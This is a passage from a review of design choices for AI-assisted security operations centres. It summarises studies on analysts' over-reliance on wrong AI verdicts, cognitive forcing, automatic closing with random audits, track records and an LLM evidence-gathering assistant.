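Hiding the explanations reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday found that attackers can sometimes derive their own explanations from a model's verdicts. They can also obtain reports that have been shared or leaked. Limiting queries can slow down an attacker who is probing the detector, but it doesn't stop one from using a report they already have.

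Designers can also make the explanations less revealing. *DeepLeak* (2026) tested 15 explanation methods and reduced leakage about which records were in the training data by up to 95%, with little loss of usefulness. This protects the people or organisations in the training data, but the result does not show whether the detector becomes harder to copy or evade.

Access limits are easier to apply in a SOC than in a consumer product. A SOC can show explanations only to the analysts who need them and protect the tickets that contain them. But a phisher can install a consumer anti-phishing tool and read its explanations. Withholding explanations from the public would also deprive ordinary users of the help that explained warnings gave participants in the PhishXplain experiment.

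## Which designs help people reject wrong verdicts?

In Microsoft's phishing trial, professional analysts missed nearly half of the attacks that the AI agent had wrongly cleared, although they knew roughly how often its verdicts were right. Designers have tried to prevent such mistakes by changing what people see, when they see it, and which alerts they have to judge.

### Evidence without a recommendation

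*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that shows SHAP evidence for and against each possible type of attack but doesn't recommend one, so people have no verdict to simply accept. The tool also selects which groups of features to show, such as packet counts or timing. It learned to do this by imitating simulated analysts, programs that had learned by trial and error which features to request.

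Thirteen people tested it, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before. They classified four alerts with each of three displays, choosing between four types of attack and two types of harmless traffic:

| Display | Correct | Seconds per alert | Trust in the explanations (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 65.4% (34 of 52) | 187 | 5.23 |
| Only the features the tool selected | 86.5% (45 of 52) | 142 | 4.95 |
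| Free switching between the two | 65.4% (34 of 52) | 183 | 4.94 |

Selecting the features raised accuracy by 21.1 percentage points (p = 0.008) and cut the time taken by 24%. The gain came from the selection rather than the evidence format, because people also had explanations when they saw all the features, and reported using them about as much. Nobody saw a recommendation, so the study did not test whether withholding one helps. The switching display always came last and had its own set of alerts, so fatigue or harder alerts may explain its poor result.

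Seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from alerts where a classifier had mistaken harmless traffic for an attack. Each person saw one such alert per display. Nobody classified it correctly with all the features, but 7 of the 13 did with the selected ones. On its own, ContextBuddy got one of the study's three alerts of this kind right. If that alert was one of the two used in this comparison, roughly half the participants would have seen it, and they could have answered correctly just by choosing the type with the most evidence, since a display can imply a recommendation without stating one.

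The paper's larger results come from simulated analysts, which adopted a feature suggested by ContextBuddy only if it raised the classifier's confidence. Access to these suggestions raised F1 by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on UNSW-NB15, although in about 15 cases adopting a suggestion turned a correct decision into a wrong one. The extra features therefore helped a classifier, but a simulation that follows a fixed rule cannot show whether misleading evidence would persuade a human analyst.

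A study outside security tested recommendations more directly. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or contact the police. A biased AI's recommendations swayed both groups, but its descriptive flags did not. This is good evidence that wording a verdict as an instruction increases over-reliance. But people who ignore a biased flag might also ignore an accurate one.

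### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and having to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. The table shows how people did at identifying the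 ingredient to replace:

| | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct on all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, which suggests that people became less accurate when the AI was right. Based on the averages, their accuracy on those questions appears to have fallen from about 72% to 67%. That drop is small enough to be due to chance, but if it is real, forcing replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance.

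This trade-off gets worse as the AI improves. If forcing always raised people's accuracy by 19 points on wrong verdicts and lowered it by 5 points on right ones, it would reduce overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. If 95 of 100 "harmless" verdicts were correct, for example, forcing would help people catch about one more attack but cause about five more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a missed attack is at least five times as bad as a false alarm.

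Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A 30-second wait on each of the 1,098 alerts in the base-rate example would add more than nine hours, although analysts could use some of that time to examine the evidence. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting.

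A later study suggests that people who first judge a case correctly may still accept a wrong verdict when they see it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. In one case, a fictitious AI contradicted the testimony. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But when the first group then saw the assessment and could confirm or change it, only 43% gave the right answer. In the other group, 34% were right at the same step, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.26).

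Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's answer, while 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. That can be a reasonable response to conflicting evidence from an AI of unknown accuracy, and an analyst who marked an alert "uncertain" might at least prompt someone else to investigate. A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer testimony, again found that judging first had almost no benefit once people had seen the AI's assessment. Of those who judged first, 31% were right on all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 30% of those who saw the AI's assessment first.

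Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI for a second opinion and having a third party examine disagreements. In a SOC, the software could save the analyst's first judgement and send the alert to a colleague if the detector disagreed. This would preserve a correct first judgement when the detector is wrong, but analysts would have to judge every alert unaided, which would lose much of the time the AI is supposed to save.

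Explanations can also be a form of cognitive forcing. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people only part of an explanation, so they had to work out the rest. In two studies, with 264 and 210 people, this reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefit more from forcing, so it may be least effective for the people who need it most.

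For experts, relying on AI too little may be a greater danger than relying on it too much. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that experienced analysts who already distrust AI may rely on it too little if its recommendation arrives late. They did not test this, and the meal and guilt experiments used lay people. But analysts in the phishing trial dismissed 12% of the attacks that the agent had correctly flagged, even though they could see its verdict, so a design that increased their distrust could let more attacks through.

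### Letting software close cleared alerts

A SOC can also let software close everything the AI calls harmless and give people only the alerts it flags. This costs less than human review of the cleared alerts when:

q × d × M < (1 − q) × f × F + R

Here q is the share of cleared alerts that are really attacks, d is the share of those attacks that reviewers would catch, and f is the share of harmless alerts that they would wrongly escalate. M, F and R are the costs of a missed attack, a false alarm and one review.

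In the phishing trial, 5% of the emails the agent cleared were attacks (q = 5%). Analysts who saw the agent's verdict caught 54% of these attacks and raised false alarms on 14% of the correctly cleared emails. Ignoring review time, closing cleared emails automatically would be better if a missed attack were less than about five times as bad as a false alarm. If each review were a tenth as bad as a false alarm, that limit would rise to about nine. Few SOCs would consider a missed attack only nine times as bad, so at this error rate people should probably keep reviewing cleared emails.

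When missed attacks are very rare, however, automatic closing is the only practical choice. In the base-rate example, only one of the 98,902 events the detector clears is an attack. Reviewers with the same error rates would have about an even chance of catching it, but they would also raise nearly 14,000 false alarms, more than any SOC could handle.

The drawback of automatic closing is that nobody sees the alert, so every wrong clearance stands and an explanation can't help. Automatic closing deliberately bypasses analysts' judgement, while Ndichu and colleagues call for interfaces that strengthen it instead. It also doesn't make people any better at judging the alerts they still receive.

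Random audits of closed alerts can limit the damage. If a share q of the closed alerts are attacks, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^n. In the earlier example of an attacker who sends 1,000 variants of a malicious file, the share of cleared files that are malicious rises from 1% to 10%, which raises the chance that an audit of 30 files includes a malicious one from 26% to 96%. An audit is therefore quite likely to reveal a burst of repeated attacks, if the auditor recognises the files as malicious.

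Audits are much worse at finding isolated attacks. If 300 random audits find nothing, the SOC can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its closed alerts are attacks. Among 10,000 closed alerts, nearly 100 could still be attacks. Auditing more of the low-confidence closures would probably find more attacks for the same effort, but some audits must stay random because attackers look for files that the detector clears with high confidence.

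Auditors also shouldn't know that the AI has cleared an alert, because analysts in the phishing trial missed far more of the wrongly cleared attacks when they saw the agent's verdict. A SOC could mix the audit alerts into the ordinary queue without labels, so that analysts judge them like any others.

### Feedback and displayed track records

A tool could show analysts how its past verdicts turned out, for example that 8 of its last 10 port-scan alerts were real attacks. Separate records for each type of alert would be most useful, because a detector that is reliable on malware may be poor on port scans. Feedback on outcomes may work better than a stated reliability figure, as it did in the 2018 phishing experiments by Chen, Mishler and colleagues.

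People may use a system for years without knowing how often it is right. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a program that prison officials in Catalonia use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk reoffend, but the software doesn't display this figure, and officials disagree with its ratings only 3.2% of the time. Displaying the figure might make them question high-risk ratings more often. The 3.2% doesn't prove that officials rely on the software too much, though, because it also covers low-risk ratings, which may be much more reliable.

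A SOC needs confirmed outcomes to calculate a track record, and often gets them late or never. Suppose a detector raises 40 port-scan alerts in a month. Analysts investigate 20, find that 15 are real attacks, and close the other 20 without investigating them. The track record would be 75% if the SOC counts only the investigated alerts, or 37.5% if it counts the others as false alarms. The true figure could be anything from 37.5% to 87.5%. The investigated alerts are also unlikely to be typical, because analysts tend to pick the most suspicious ones.

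Treating the analyst's decision as the confirmed outcome can also hide the AI's mistakes. In the university SOC that Banstola, Irving and colleagues studied, analysts closed all 38 tickets that the AI assistant had labeled benign. A record based on those decisions would show the assistant's benign verdicts as 100% correct, even if the analysts had copied its mistakes. Displaying that record could make analysts check even less.

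Small samples are also misleading. With 8 real attacks in 10 alerts, the 95% confidence interval for the detector's accuracy runs from about 44% to 97%, so a display should at least show the number of cases. Random audits would help because they produce outcomes for alerts that nobody would otherwise investigate. Audit feedback would also reach analysts sooner than news of a breach, which might take months.

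### Gathering evidence and leaving the decision to the analyst

The assistant in that university SOC takes over the searches analysts do before making a decision. It looks up an outside address in threat-intelligence services, searches the logs for the computer that contacted it, and identifies the computer's owner. It has read-only access to the SOC's records, so a mistaken run can't disable an account or block a machine. It also drafts a verdict and a recommended action, so this is not a pure test of giving analysts evidence without a recommendation.

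The fieldwork lasted about 14 months, and analysts other than the researchers used the assistant during the last four. Three of the six analysts who used it handled 100 of the 108 tickets.

Banstola and colleagues found that analysts accepted the assistant's evidence more often than its judgement. They kept all or part of its text on 98 tickets (91%), its verdict on 72 (67%) and its recommended action on 74 (69%). On the other 34 tickets they deleted the recommended action, and they never added a stronger one. Their changes could therefore prevent needless work but did not strengthen the response to any attack that the assistant had underestimated.

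Analysts did some of their own checking, adding screenshots to 51 tickets and filling gaps in the assistant's evidence by hand on 12. They sent the assistant follow-up messages on only 17 tickets, most often to ask for raw evidence. Of the seven "malicious" drafts that analysts closed as benign, the researchers considered only one a clear mistake by the assistant. In most of the others, the verdict depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a known attack pattern.

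The screenshots that convinced analysts were easy to trust because a separate program captured them, and the language model, which handles only text, could not have forged them. But a genuine screenshot can be irrelevant. When the assistant mistook malware mentioned in an alert's reference notes for malware on the computer, a genuine screenshot of a page about that malware would not have exposed the mistake.

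The researchers estimate that the assistant saved its three main users 30–50% of their time per ticket. One user took a median of 9.9 minutes with the assistant, compared with their own estimate of 10 to 20 minutes without it. Another took a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of about 15. The third took 20.6 minutes, which was longer than their estimate for a routine ticket (8 minutes) but within their estimate for a complex one (20 to 30). The saving is uncertain because nobody timed the manual work and analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant. The timer also kept running during interruptions, which would make the saving look smaller than it was.

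### Comparing the designs

In this table, a dash means that none of the results above gives a usable figure:

| Design | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence without a recommendation | Lower in the crisis-hotline experiment; – in security | – | 24% less per alert, probably because of feature selection |
| Cognitive forcing | 64% to 48% in the meal experiment; no clear benefit in the guilt experiments | Possibly 28% to 33% in the meal experiment | Up to 30 seconds more per case in the waiting version |
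| Automatic closing | Every wrong clearance stands | No correct clearance is rejected | Saves all review of cleared alerts, minus audits |
| Feedback and track records | – (calibration improved in the phishing experiments) | – (as for over-reliance) | – |
| Evidence gathering | – | – | An estimated 30–50% less per ticket |

The security studies measured time savings better than they measured over-reliance. Cognitive forcing has the most direct evidence of helping people reject wrong answers, but that evidence comes from lay people choosing ingredients. The benefit largely disappeared in the guilt experiments. A SOC trying cognitive forcing could limit it to cleared alerts where a missed attack would do serious damage, such as those involving an administrator's account. Analysts would then lose little time, and the extra false alarms would be easier to justify.

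Combining designs could also make up for some of their weaknesses. Closing alerts automatically would free up time for unlabelled audits, and the audits would supply outcomes for a track record that doesn't just repeat the AI's verdicts. An evidence-gathering assistant could shorten each audit, provided it withheld its verdict until the analyst had recorded a decision.
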